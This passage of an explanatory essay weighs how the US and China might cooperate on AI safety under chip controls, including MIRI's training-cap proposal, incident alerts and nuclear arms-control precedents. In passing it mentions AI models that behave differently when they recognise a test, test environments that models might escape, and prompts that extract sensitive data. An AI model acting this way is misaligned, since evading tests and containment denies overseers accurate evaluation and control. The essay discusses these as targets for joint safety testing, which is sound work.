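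Mallaby's optimism about China rests partly on an eight-day visit, during which about 30 conversations on AI convinced him that people there cared about safety. He acknowledges that this was not an exhaustive survey, and that his Chinese translator warned him the Party had little will to do anything but accelerate. McGuire replies that the US lead will grow as models need more computing power. He said on the podcast that Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and, by Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times worse in two years. Events in 2026 support Mallaby on the size of the lead so far, but not on what easing the controls achieves, since Beijing mostly declined the H200s that Washington offered in January.

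McGuire, Anthropic and Bessent want to preserve the American lead. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. McGuire sees only two alternatives to pressure. The US could help China catch up and hope it behaves well, or it could wait for a disaster to change China's mind. He also says any agreement China made today would be impossible to verify.

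But McGuire's plan requires better American models to detect cheating on a later agreement, and he doesn't explain how they would. A lead over China also does little about the other danger Mallaby describes. A criminal can still do a great deal of damage by hacking with an open-weight Chinese model that is eight months behind the frontier.

MIRI wants both countries to stop training large AI models. Its researchers' draft agreement, published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. That limit is about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, so it would forbid new models on the scale of those from 2024. The plan's great advantage is that it also restricts American companies, which would answer the Chinese suspicion that safety is an excuse for containment. Unlike a rule about release, it would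 also cover models that companies use only internally. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a less drastic agreement that would restrict development only when models came close to posing a global threat. Its controls on computing power would apply equally to both countries and replace the unilateral ones.

Only the US and China would have to agree at first, since together they hold about 90% of the world's frontier computing power, according to *MAD problem*. But they would have to accept inspections or report their data centres' activity to an international body. MIRI's memo contains no Chinese statement agreeing to anything like this, and Trump opposes strong regulation of the same companies. If very dangerous AI is close, MIRI's proposal is the only one of the four that would certainly slow it down, but both governments are also furthest from accepting it.

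### Cooperation while the controls stay

Some measures require neither easing chip controls nor much trust, because each country benefits even if the other is insincere. Incident alerts are the clearest example. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of incidents that are already public. Officials could then practise using an alert channel without revealing anything secret. As of January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that American officials could learn from how this worked.

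Experts could also compare how they test models. Sheehan proposes discussing how to evaluate loss of control, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that models can't escape. Singer would add how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. The two countries could even adopt the same tests without sharing their results. They couldn't then check each other's work, but they would run less risk of leaking technical secrets.

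Sharing safety research can be dangerous because much of it also helps developers build stronger models. The table combines warnings from RAND and Singer.

| Material | Use in safety work | Risk in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that measure hacking ability | Show whether a model is dangerous | A developer can train a model on them |
| Methods of training models on human ratings | Make models refuse harmful requests | They can instil Party ideology just as well |
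| Discoveries about how models work inside | Help developers check that a model is safe | Some have led to more efficient models, which are especially useful to a country short of chips |
| Prompts that extract sensitive data | Reveal gaps in safeguards | Attackers can use them |
| Specialist biology knowledge fed into models | Helps assess the danger | It could help someone make a weapon |

RAND therefore prefers topics such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting. Chinese researchers will probably discover many of the technical methods anyway, but RAND notes that a delay of months could still matter if progress becomes much faster. The Carnegie Endowment would judge each method by weighing how much it improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a method made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries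 to use it. This rule is sensible, but nobody can yet measure either percentage with much confidence.

### Nuclear precedents

During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. These locks prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. According to RAND, earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made this cooperation possible, while the lack of such contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. Similarly, a Chinese general might put an AI system to more dangerous uses if American methods had made it somewhat more reliable.

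In 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. McGuire stresses that it took a near-disaster to produce these agreements, and that China has had no comparable experience. The test ban is still encouraging, because it shows that rivals can agree on limits without inspecting each other. Each side could detect most forbidden tests from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, after failing to agree on inspections. A limit on releasing dangerous open-weight AI models would likewise be much easier to police than a limit on training, because everyone can see when a model's weights are published, but outsiders can't see a training run inside a company.

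Mallaby's preferred model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told him that the comparison is weak because a nuclear weapon is easy to distinguish from a reactor, whereas the same AI model can have civilian and military uses. China also differs from those countries because it is competing at the frontier of AI and has not agreed to stay out of the race.

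The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea is closer to the staged trade in the worked example. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under international monitoring, and the United States promised fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. The freeze held for eight years. Then a new American administration accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and the reactors were never finished.

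Washington never made this kind of offer to Moscow. As McGuire notes, neither superpower helped the other's nuclear weapons programme. From the 1970s onwards, each accepted limits on its own weapons in exchange for limits on the other's.
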